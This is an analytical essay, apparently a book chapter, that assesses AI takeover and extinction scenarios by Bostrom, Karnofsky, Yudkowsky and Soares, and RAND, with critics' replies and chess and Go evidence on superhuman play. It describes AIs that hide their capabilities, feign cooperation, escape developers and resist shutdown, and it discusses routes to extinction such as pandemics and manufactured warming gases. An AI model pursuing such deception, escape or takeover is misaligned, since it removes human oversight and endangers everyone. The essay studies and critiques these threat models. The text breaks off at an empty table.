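The nanotechnology scenario depends on an AI inventing machines that nobody has built. Another way to look for a lower bound is to assume less about the AI. If agents no cleverer than people could take control of the world by methods people already use, then an agent with all their abilities and more could too. This argument doesn't require guessing what the AI might invent.

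The scenarios differ in how much ability they assume. Nick Bostrom's 2014 scenario requires a system that outperforms people at everything that matters for gaining power, whereas Holden Karnofsky's 2022 scenario requires only systems that roughly equal people. A 2025 story by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts with an AI whose ability is somewhere in between.

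### Bostrom's superpowers

In *Cognitive superpowers*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether a digital agent that wanted to control the world could do so. He thinks familiar measures of ability are little help, because even knowing that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455 would give us no idea what it could do. He therefore lists six tasks that matter for gaining power: improving one's own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and doing work that earns money. A system that is good enough at one of these tasks has what he calls a superpower.

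His takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that can improve itself with a lot of human help. Then it becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are, and its abilities grow rapidly until it has all six superpowers. In the third phase it hides how capable it has become, pretends to be cooperative, escapes by persuasion or hacking if its developers have isolated it, and secretly gathers money and computing power. In the last phase it no longer needs secrecy and acts openly, perhaps beginning with a strike that kills everyone who could oppose it.

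Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the details, which he says are unknowable and meant only as illustration. He writes that a concrete scenario can "at best establish a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently" a superintelligence could reach its goal. This means that the agent would take no longer than the scenario suggests, if it can reach the goal at all. Bostrom relies on a more general argument for the outcome itself. He thinks a superintelligence would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals if it had no intellectual equals and people had not put effective safety measures in place beforehand.

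He defines each superpower by comparison with other agents. A system has the hacking superpower only if it is much better than the people defending the computers, and the technology superpower only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. Anyone who grants an AI these superpowers has therefore already granted that its opponents will lose at those tasks, which a critic would want to dispute. So the scenario meets the third of the four conditions, surviving the opponents' response, largely by definition.

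Bostrom expects so much from intelligence because he thinks people dominate the planet thanks to brains with slightly more faculties than those of other animals. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's reply that brains had grown far more in size and complexity before people appeared, without any such gain in power. The discussion in *Superintelligence 8* adds that people may owe their success mainly to how well they store and pass on knowledge. If so, the number of agents and how easily they share what they learn could matter as much as how clever each one is.

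Bostrom also argues that a united and patient humanity, with only its present abilities and no opponents, could eventually settle much of the reachable universe. If so, human-level intelligence would be enough to achieve almost anything without opposition. An AI attempting a takeover would face opposition, and Karnofsky addresses this by assuming a large number of AIs.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

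Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He briefly repeats Bostrom's case and expects many readers to find it convincing. But he thinks the danger doesn't depend on abilities vastly beyond ours, so he sets such abilities aside and assumes an AI that can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He also postpones the question of motive, assuming that people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He then asks whether these systems would succeed, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

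Karnofsky compares these systems to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about such people and should worry as much about AI systems without bodies.

The size of this population comes from a calculation. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained it could afterwards run many copies. Suppose that training takes F operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that each copy needs r operations per second. The same amount of computing could then run N copies for t seconds, where

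N = F / (r × t).

Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. He sets F at 10^30 and r at 10^14. Dividing F by r gives 10^16 seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so that is about 317 million years, enough to run 317 million copies for a year each.

Karnofsky calls this several hundred million. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. He considers it only a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could find ways to run more copies on each one. The comparison with workers is probably too cautious, since software doesn't sleep. Copies running all year would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion people working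 2,000 hours each.

However, the number of copies is very sensitive to the two inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running the system takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training is ten times her central estimate of the computing that would be available in 2036, roughly when he imagines the system arriving. He points out that her central assumptions together would give even more copies, because they have human-level AI arriving later and needing more computing to train. But the number falls if human-level AI arrives early and needs little computing to train.

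| Operations for training | Operations per second for each copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 (Karnofsky) | 10^14 (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
| 10^30 (Karnofsky) | 10^15 (Cotra's central estimate) | 32 million |
| 10^29 (Cotra's central estimate for 2036) | 10^15 (Cotra's central estimate) | 3.2 million |
| 5 × 10^26 (roughly the largest runs of 2025) | 10^14 (Karnofsky) | 160,000 |

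Some of the inputs have changed since 2022. The world's population has grown from 7.9 billion to about 8.3 billion, which barely affects the comparison, but training runs have grown much faster. When Karnofsky wrote, Google's PaLM had one of the largest training runs that a developer had described, at about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Public estimates for the largest runs of 2025 are around 5 × 10^26, which is 200 times as much but still only 1/2,000 of what he assumed. If a system trained on that scale could do everything a remote worker can, the computing power used to train it could run about 160,000 copies for a year, which is roughly the staff of one large technology company and far too few to rival humanity. The developer would probably own other computers and could rent more, so the population might grow quickly, but it would start much smaller than in Karnofsky's estimate.

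The computing needed to run a copy also varies more than it seemed to. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models' answers by having them write out long chains of reasoning first, so a copy working on a hard problem uses much more computing than one answering a simple question.

The result is also hard to apply to a superintelligence because a more intelligent system may need more computing power. If only a few thousand copies fit on the available computers, it would lack the numbers that made the human-level systems dangerous. It could run human-level systems as helpers if it could rely on them to cooperate. Otherwise it would have to make up for its small numbers with superior ability, which Karnofsky wanted to avoid assuming.

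### What the copies would do

Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. Companies would use copies of AI systems for research, finance and management, and perhaps later to operate vehicles, robots and weapons. Most of the copies would behave well while they waited for a chance to act together. Karnofsky compares them to a discontented population that avoids hopeless local uprisings and waits until a revolution can succeed. He expects some warning signs, but notes that countries often go from peace to civil war quickly despite them.

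People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would need what he calls an AI headquarters, property where they could run without fear of shutdown. He suggests in broad terms that they could get one by recruiting human allies, deceiving the company whose computers they run on, or making a deal with a government. From there they could build up money, equipment and numbers until they were able to overpower everyone else. People might hesitate to attack a headquarters that could do serious damage in return, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

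He also considers a cautious world in which people run very few human-level AIs, and quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single system that escaped in that world could build up a population by copying itself onto other people's computers.

People already do nearly everything in this scenario, including hacking computers, trading shares, bribing officials and hiding money, so Karnofsky's argument doesn't need new physics or an untested technology. He says less about why the defenders would lose. He considers the objection that rival companies and governments would keep one another in check, and replies that this wouldn't help if AI systems everywhere coordinated against people. But he assumed that coordination at the start. If the systems had different goals, or if many of them reliably did what their owners wanted, the defenders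 would also have millions of AI systems working for them.

Karnofsky also writes that a large population of AIs would probably find "some way" to protect itself from shutdown, and he offers his ways of getting a headquarters only as examples. The defender of the nanotechnology scenario similarly says that a superintelligence would get past any obstacle, without specifying how. Karnofsky's claim is easier to accept. Armed groups and criminal organisations with ordinary human abilities sometimes survive for decades while governments try to destroy them, though this falls far short of defeating every government at once.

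### A story about one possible path

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, includes a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable. As Jakub Kraus summarises it in a review for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Sable gets round its safety measures, steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It then causes a pandemic, turns itself into a true superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. The early steps need a system only moderately better than people, but the factories at the end are the same technology as in Yudkowsky's older scenario.

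The authors don't predict that events will happen this way. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the online magazine The Argument, notes that they take pains to present the story as one possibility among many. *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, a short note on the website of Soares's institute, MIRI, describes such scenarios about artificial superintelligence (ASI) as proofs of concept that can set "rough lower bounds", and calls any attempt to predict the details of a takeover fairly hopeless. The note also gives a better reason for writing them, which is that they can correct false assumptions, such as the belief that governments would have time to respond. One plausible story is enough to refute the claim that no such story exists, but far from enough to establish how the real events would end.

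Yudkowsky and Soares base their confidence on the idea behind the Deep Blue example, that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, explains in his review of their book that they call such outcomes "easy calls". For example, we can predict that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water, even though nobody can predict how each molecule will move. Predicting when and how somebody will build a superintelligence, or what steps it would take to defeat us, is a "hard call", because small changes in circumstances would alter the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares regard human extinction as an easy call if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.

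People can easily predict that the ice will melt because they know what causes melting and have watched it happen many times. They also know what would prevent it, such as putting the cup in a freezer. No one has watched a superintelligence try to take over, so predicting a takeover depends entirely on the argument for what would cause one. Adler divides that argument into three claims: the system would end up with goals its makers didn't intend, those goals would be easier to achieve without people, and the system would be capable enough to get rid of people. Sable's success illustrates the third claim but isn't evidence for it, since the story was written so that Sable would win.

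### What the reviewers dispute

Even people who accept much of the story disagree about the third claim. Adler reports that the journalist Timothy B. Lee fully expects an AI to escape from a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet and cause significant damage. But Lee doubts that it could do enough damage to wipe people out, partly because he doubts that being so intelligent would make that much difference.

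Kraus raises a similar objection. He accepts that a superintelligence might think much faster than people and copy itself in minutes, but he thinks it might still need a long time to invent new weapons, especially if it were only moderately superhuman. Each obstacle that Sable overcomes also suggests a defence. The company might have stopped Sable if it had reacted when Sable began to think in a language nobody could interpret, or if it had guarded its computers better. Cheaper AI models could monitor a more capable one for signs of malice. A superintelligence might also arrive in a world that already contained billions of competent AI agents, some of which might side with people.

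He also finds that the rest of the world does surprisingly little while Sable acts. By the time it finishes training, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no serious safety testing and hundreds of companies start using it just as carelessly. Intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus thinks these assumptions are already unrealistic and would be much less plausible in a world with systems as capable as Sable. Any one of these mistakes is believable, since institutions do make mistakes like them, but the story requires all of them to happen.

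The reviewer for The Argument is much more sympathetic on this point and considers it the strongest part of the book. She compares people who plan to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning to raid the kitchen for biscuits. Children don't know which clues give them away, so an attentive parent easily defeats their plans. She also doubts that people would follow even a perfect containment plan. Her main complaint is that the authors barely defend two other premises: that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions well without also giving it long-term goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

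The comparison with parents is useful because it depends on a general gap in knowledge and planning, so nobody has to describe exactly how the AI would win. But parents also own the house, earn the money and are physically stronger. An AI would begin with none of these advantages, so the scenarios have to include a way for it to get them.

### Power plants, chip factories and robots

An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who keep its hardware running. Its chips need electricity, and most electricity comes from grids that people fuel, monitor and repair. If everyone died suddenly, large grids would probably start to fail within days. Chips also wear out eventually, and the factories that make them depend on specialised suppliers in many countries. To keep running without people, an AI would first need robots that could do all this work, or some way to do without it.

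Bostrom thinks one human helper would probably be enough. But he assumes the helper would start a process that quickly leads to self-copying machines, and that was the least supported part of the nanotechnology scenario.

People who accept the scenario's conclusion but not its nanotechnology point instead to the hardware that humans would leave behind. Solar panels work for 25 years or more, and a world without people would still contain a great many usable chips. A few robots might be able to build others from scrap. With no competitors or deadline, they could eventually make new chips by slow, simple methods that no company would use. Sceptics reply that robots made from salvaged parts may be less precise with each generation, so the process might break down before it produced any chips.

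Whether salvage would work depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to run a human-level mind, a figure Karnofsky's calculation also uses. A single advanced AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. If a mind needs 10^14 operations per second, one chip and a modest set of solar panels could run it. If it needs ten thousand such chips, salvage looks far less promising. Assuming that a mind needs little computing power therefore yields a huge population of copies and also makes it easier for a few survivors to rebuild.

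### Waiting and ruling through people

An AI need not remove people at the start. In Karnofsky's main scenario, the systems wait while people install them throughout the economy and build robots for them. MIRI likewise expects people to hand over more and more infrastructure to AI because doing so is profitable, and expects a superintelligence to hire or manipulate people to build whatever is missing. MIRI concludes that the AI would need people only briefly.

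The note uses living things to show how quickly such building could go. Algae are in effect solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day, and trees make construction material largely out of air. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could at least match what biology does. Like Drexler's calculations, these examples support a claim about what finished machines could do, but not about how long a designer would need to make machines that could run a power station.

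Waiting is risky because people have longer to notice what is happening, and a rival AI may appear. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a hidden conspiracy has a 2% chance of exposure each month. Its chance of staying hidden is about 78% over one year, but only about 30% over five. The monthly risk might fall as people came to rely on the systems, or rise as more systems and people became involved. Waiting therefore makes the second condition, enough time and resources, easier to meet, and the third harder.

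An AI could also take control without killing or removing anyone. If it secretly directed companies or governments, it could keep the staff of power plants and chip factories at work and replace them gradually or not at all. Karnofsky wouldn't count secret influence alone as defeat, but he would if the AI went on to enslave people or contain them by force. The logistical objection is therefore strong against sudden extinction but much weaker against a slow seizure of power.

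### Which conditions the authors argue for

The scenarios rely on assumptions in different places. The table sets each one against the four conditions for a listed strategy.

| Condition | Bostrom's four phases | Karnofsky's copies | The story of Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | Argued for hacking and persuasion; assumed for self-copying machines | Argued, since people already do nearly all of it | Plausible for the early steps; assumed for the microscopic factories |
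| Enough time and resources | Assumed, through rapid self-improvement | Argued from the copy estimate, which could be thousands of times too high at the start | Assumed, through self-improvement |
| Survives the opponents' response | Built into the definition of a superpower | Partly argued from hiding and deterrence; the AIs' coordination is an assumption | Assumed, through careless companies and mistaken agencies |
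| Able to carry out every step | Assumed once the system has all six superpowers | Assumed for office work; factories and robots only sketched | Narrated step by step, with success assumed |

Karnofsky makes the best case that a takeover is physically possible because he assumes the least about each system's ability. But he has to assume more about its situation: that there are enough copies, that they act together, and that people fail to stop them in time. Anyone who doubts those assumptions can't get a lower bound from his scenario by replacing the copies with something cleverer, because that would assume the superhuman ability his scenario avoids.

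## RAND's attempt to write extinction scenarios

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published extinction scenarios in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote for RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War studies of nuclear strategy. The three researchers doubted that advanced AI was dangerous, whereas Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Karnofsky already thought it was when they wrote their scenarios. The RAND researchers examined whether an AI could kill every human being, but not whether one would try.

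Vermeer described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), an article for Scientific American. He wrote that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more tangible concerns than AI doom. The RAND team found no route to extinction in some cases, where this scepticism may have led it to stop looking too soon. In other cases it conceded, against that inclination, that a route might work.

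### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

Many people express the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage, but Vermeer and his colleagues doubted that such figures help policymakers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against them in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that we would ask for evidence if somebody announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, and that the forecasts about AI do not come from any validated model.

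The RAND team therefore tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are numerous, adaptable and widely spread.

One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but it cannot be proved by failed attempts to write one, however many there are. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", even a scenario with a 60% chance of killing everyone would not refute it. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that claims about AI doom lack the falsifiability that science requires. RAND's hypothesis is falsifiable, but it is that the danger cannot be demonstrated, so failing to refute it does not test the danger itself.

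The team based its scenarios on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which people commonly regard as threats to the species. Lathrop and Moon had both contributed to a survey of global catastrophic risks for RAND by Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues (2024), which covered those three along with AI, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. Apart from AI itself, the three are the only hazards in the survey that an agent could plausibly cause. Experts have studied them for decades, which made them easier to analyse. But the team started from what people already fear, and none of the three hazards requires an invention as unfamiliar as Yudkowsky's microscopic factories.

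### Nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate warming

The team considered several ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or it might gain control of weapons without permission. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, a news article that quotes the report at length, the team "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction."

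Vermeer's explanation in Scientific American is mostly physical. Even if an AI launched all of the 12,000-plus warheads that nine countries own, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. This is the team's strongest result, because people survive even if the AI wins every contest with its human opponents. A cleverer planner can't get more energy out of the same warheads. The result depends on estimates of nuclear winter that nobody has tested at full scale, and on the arsenal staying roughly as it is.

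The team was less sure about pandemics. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A catastrophe would have to spare only one person in a million to reduce today's 8.3 billion people to about 8,000. People who had isolated themselves would be the hardest to reach, so an AI would need to act again after the disease had spread. By then it might have lost the workers who kept its power stations and data centres running. Vermeer and his colleagues could neither determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

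Other researchers disagree about whether an AI could get such a disease made in the first place. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that the work is like assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into doing the work. Even if Larsen is right, an AI could still face the problem of the isolated survivors.

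The RAND team did not think ordinary climate change could kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it. But they called the deliberate manufacture of gases with a far stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of their hypothesis. They did not count it as an actual falsification because they could not see clearly what AI would contribute. An AI would need to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing and conceal both its purpose and its effects. Physics does not prevent this plan, so it would fail only if people noticed and stopped it.

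These verdicts concern one hazard at a time. According to The Sociable, the team accepted that a capable adversary would probably combine several. A less deadly disease might be enough if another attack followed it, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, adds that some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. Nuclear weapons could therefore contribute to extinction even if the team is right that they could not cause it alone.

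### The abilities an AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded from their scenarios that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, access to the physical systems that create the threat, a way to survive without human maintainers, and enough skill at persuasion and deception to get help and avoid detection. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of them would fail, though he thinks people could plausibly build one that had them all, even by accident.

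The four requirements are not independent, since an AI that is good at persuasion could use that skill to gain access to physical systems. Treating them as independent can make the outcome look less likely than it is. To take invented figures, if each requirement were 30% likely and independent of the others, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.3^4, or less than 1%. If instead one requirement were 30% likely, and meeting it made each of the other three 80% likely, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.8^3, or about 15%.

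The requirements may also be less general than they sound. The team thought nobody could cause extreme warming unintentionally, because the work would have to be hidden from human observers. An AI that people could no longer stop would not need to hide its work, and it could kill people as a side effect of its other plans, as in Bostrom's scenario. The requirement of a deliberate aim is therefore much more convincing while people can still intervene.

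AI may also gain easier access to physical systems. In a paper on robots, other RAND researchers warn that a single software update could put millions of machines in ordinary use under a hostile AI's control. RAND has also published a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. These papers don't predict that this will happen, but RAND's own planners clearly don't assume that AI's present lack of physical access is permanent.

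Today's systems are further from meeting the requirements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, concealment, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This list concerns loss of control rather than extinction, and it does not include surviving without human maintainers.

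### How much a failed search is worth

Dellsén's formula for failed searches applies here with some care, because only the nuclear part of the RAND study ended with the team finding no plausible route to extinction. The team left the pandemic scenario open, and in the warming scenario they found a threat but no clear role for AI.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader begins with a 50% belief that no workable route to extinction exists. Suppose also that, if there is one, it has a 20% chance of relying on nuclear weapons alone, and that RAND would have recognised such a route 90% of the time. The chance that the search would have found a route, if there were one, is then 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. The failure to find one raises the reader's belief from 50% to

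1 / (2 − 0.18), or about 55%.

Now suppose that the team had found nothing in any of the three categories, and that a workable route, if one existed, would have a 50% chance of falling within them. Even a perfect search of those categories would raise the reader's belief that no workable route exists only to 1 / (2 − 0.5), or about 67%. To raise it further, the team would have to search outside them.

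*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps paths to harm in six categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. RAND's scenarios mostly belong to only two of these categories, weapons and environmental risk. Harms in the other four need not kill everyone, but they might give an AI the means to do so later.

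Moon later worked on one of them. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), his colleague Benjamin Boudreaux describes their model of how people could gradually lose the ability to set and pursue their own goals. Each decision might feel easier, with no dramatic moment to warn people, until AI had shaped every option they saw. A study of mass killing would not cover this route to losing control.

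Vermeer and his colleagues did not claim to have covered every route to extinction. They limited their main conclusion to "the three scenarios examined in this study", in which extinction was implausible unless an actor sought it and overcame significant constraints. This was careful, but it leaves open how many routes they did not list. Jonathan Welburn, another RAND researcher, said in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) that AI would lead to many innovations "that we won't be able to imagine." The hypothesis concerns scenarios that somebody can describe, so if Welburn is right, it could remain true until an AI used a method that nobody had described.

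For the same reason, the report gives no upper bound on what a more capable planner could do. The nuclear finding comes closest to one, since it limits what anyone could do with the present arsenal alone. The other two findings depend on how well people would hide, notice and respond, and nobody knows how much a superintelligence could change that.

### Critics on both sides

A month after the report appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, replied with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It mainly objected that RAND had left out loss of control. It argued that once an AI governed people, it could order some of them to kill others or to make weapons under a pretext. Past genocides needed little technology, it added, and an AI securely in power could take as long as it liked.

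This would make RAND's obstacles of concealment and follow-up easier to overcome, and an AI that ruled over human servants would not have to maintain its own power stations until late in the plan. It would not change what the existing warheads can do, though the AI would have time to build more. But the AI must first gain that much power, so the difficulty moves to an earlier stage. Karnofsky at least tries to explain how it could. The objection therefore works well against treating the RAND report as an estimate of the whole danger from AI, and less well against the team's verdicts on particular methods, which were all they set out to give.

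The opposite criticism is that RAND takes the danger too seriously, even in its cautious concessions. In his Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Hiltzik notes that the team said extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" and adds that they thought the threats probably should be ruled out. The team's verdicts on pandemics and warming don't support such a confident dismissal. Hiltzik also says that all three scenarios require human action, but The Sociable reports that the team allowed that generally capable robots could do the physical work in the pandemic scenario instead of people.

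Hiltzik has better support in a recent remark by Vermeer, who called predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they all rely on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. This is a fair criticism of the forecasts, but some of RAND's reassurance also relies on untestable assumptions, such as that isolated communities would stay out of an AI's reach or that inspectors would notice the gases in time.

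## Chess and Go programs that outplay every human

Nobody can test whether the isolated survivors in RAND's pandemic scenario would escape a superintelligence, but board games allow a similar test on a small scale. For centuries people wrote down good ways to play chess and Go, and then built programs that play both far better than any person. The rules stayed the same and the results are easy to count, so anyone can compare the human list with what a stronger player does. Both games are also rich domains, too large for people to work out the best move in most positions.

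### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. It had first learned from thousands of games between experts and then improved by playing against itself.

Neither Lee nor the commentators expected AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program had calculated that a human player would choose that move about one time in 10,000. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, comments on the Google Arts & Culture website that the move contradicted all conventional teaching and that no experienced player would have made it.

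The 1 in 10,000 figure estimates how likely a human was to play the move, not how good the move was. AlphaGo had learned from expert games which moves humans play, and then chose one they would almost never play. The move needed no unfamiliar technique, since a beginner could have placed the stone. Experts missed it because they had been trained to see it as bad.

Lee's only win also came from an unlikely move. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* gives his move 78 in the fourth game the same odds of 1 in 10,000. Christiano's point that defenders will also have ideas nobody has listed therefore applies even to the weaker player, though in this match such an idea won Lee only one game of five.

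Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. He said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him and adds that a few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, beat the version that defeated him by 89 games to 11. The version that beat Ke Jie was therefore also far from perfect.

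### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A move that surprises experts may reflect only deeper calculation. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for more general ideas that people lack, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

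They represented each idea, or concept, as a direction in the numbers that the network computes for a chess position. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. Let z⁺(t) be the network's numbers t moves into the continuation it preferred, and z⁻(t) its numbers at the same point in one it rejected. The researchers looked for the simplest vector v (the one whose entries have the smallest total size) for which

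v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every t.

Such a vector represents something that the preferred continuation has more of throughout. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, because these positions were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late.

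They then trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept only the concepts it could learn and apply to new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed concepts that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Dommaraju Gukesh and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the analysis and 24 of 51 afterward. The most improved player went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the least improved from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts,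 stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the same square. The advanced pawn exposes the opponent's king, which makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later, even though the detour looks like a waste of time. The grandmaster missed the idea and called it clever after seeing the analysis.

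The experiment had only four players and no comparison group, so it is a proof of concept, as the researchers acknowledge. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. But the experiment does show that experts can sometimes recognise a superhuman idea as workable once they see it, so these ideas were not examples of strong uncontainability. Unlike the medieval householder with the drawing of an air conditioner, the players already knew all the rules the ideas depended on. The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could follow, because the researchers discarded concepts that the weaker program could not learn.

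### How much human play changed

If Ke Jie was right, players should have abandoned much of what they believed about Go. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, looked for such a change in 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. He focused on the first two moves, which strongly influence the rest of the opening. If combinations that differ only by the board's symmetry are counted as one, players used only 256 combinations of these moves, and the eight most common accounted for 90% of games.

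The mix of Go openings shifted sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change soon fell back to what it had been before AlphaGo. A few rare openings returned, the main families stayed the same, and the disruption was much smaller than in the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals tried radically new openings. Similarly, Beheim notes that in chess, AlphaZero arrived by itself at many of the first moves people prefer, in roughly the same proportions. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, also found many human chess concepts in its network, although AlphaZero had trained without human games.

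Research reviewed in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) found that the quality of human players' individual decisions in Go hardly changed until a free program of AlphaGo's type appeared in early 2017. Within two years it had risen by about two percentage points. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, showed no significant improvement, which is good evidence that the program caused the change.

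So the human list of openings was incomplete, but its main entries were sound. It still gave a very poor idea of how strong a program could be. Go and chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, in which a player who is d points weaker than an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game.

No human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. That 1,285-point gap implies that the best human in history would win about one game in 1,600, though this is a rough extrapolation because programs at that level get their ratings by playing other programs. Somebody who knew every human opening in 2015 could have guessed fairly well how a superhuman program would start a game, but would have had no idea how easily it would win. Human knowledge of Go gave a correct lower bound on what such a program could do, but the program's actual ability was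 far above it.

### Engines that start without a piece

In all these games the two sides began with equal forces. An AI that wanted to take over the world would begin with much less than its opponents, so it matters how far skill can make up for fewer resources. Chess players have long studied this through "odds" games, in which the stronger player starts without one of their pieces.

People who doubted that intelligence could achieve almost anything used to calculate that a grandmaster rated 2,500 would score about 99% against AlphaZero if AlphaZero played without a queen. AlphaZero's rating is about 3,500, and each missing pawn lowers a player's effective rating by about 200 points. A queen is worth at least nine pawns, so AlphaZero should play at 1,700 or below without one.

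Volunteers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, to play with a handicap. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports 31 slow games in which Leela played without a rook. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single home computer. Only players who reached 97% accuracy, as measured by the chess website Lichess, beat Leela.

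In a second event, Leela played with a larger handicap, giving up its queen while its opponent gave up one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, reports that the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Several grandmasters failed. After the organisers allowed more time, Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize despite a losing score on his first day.

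| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
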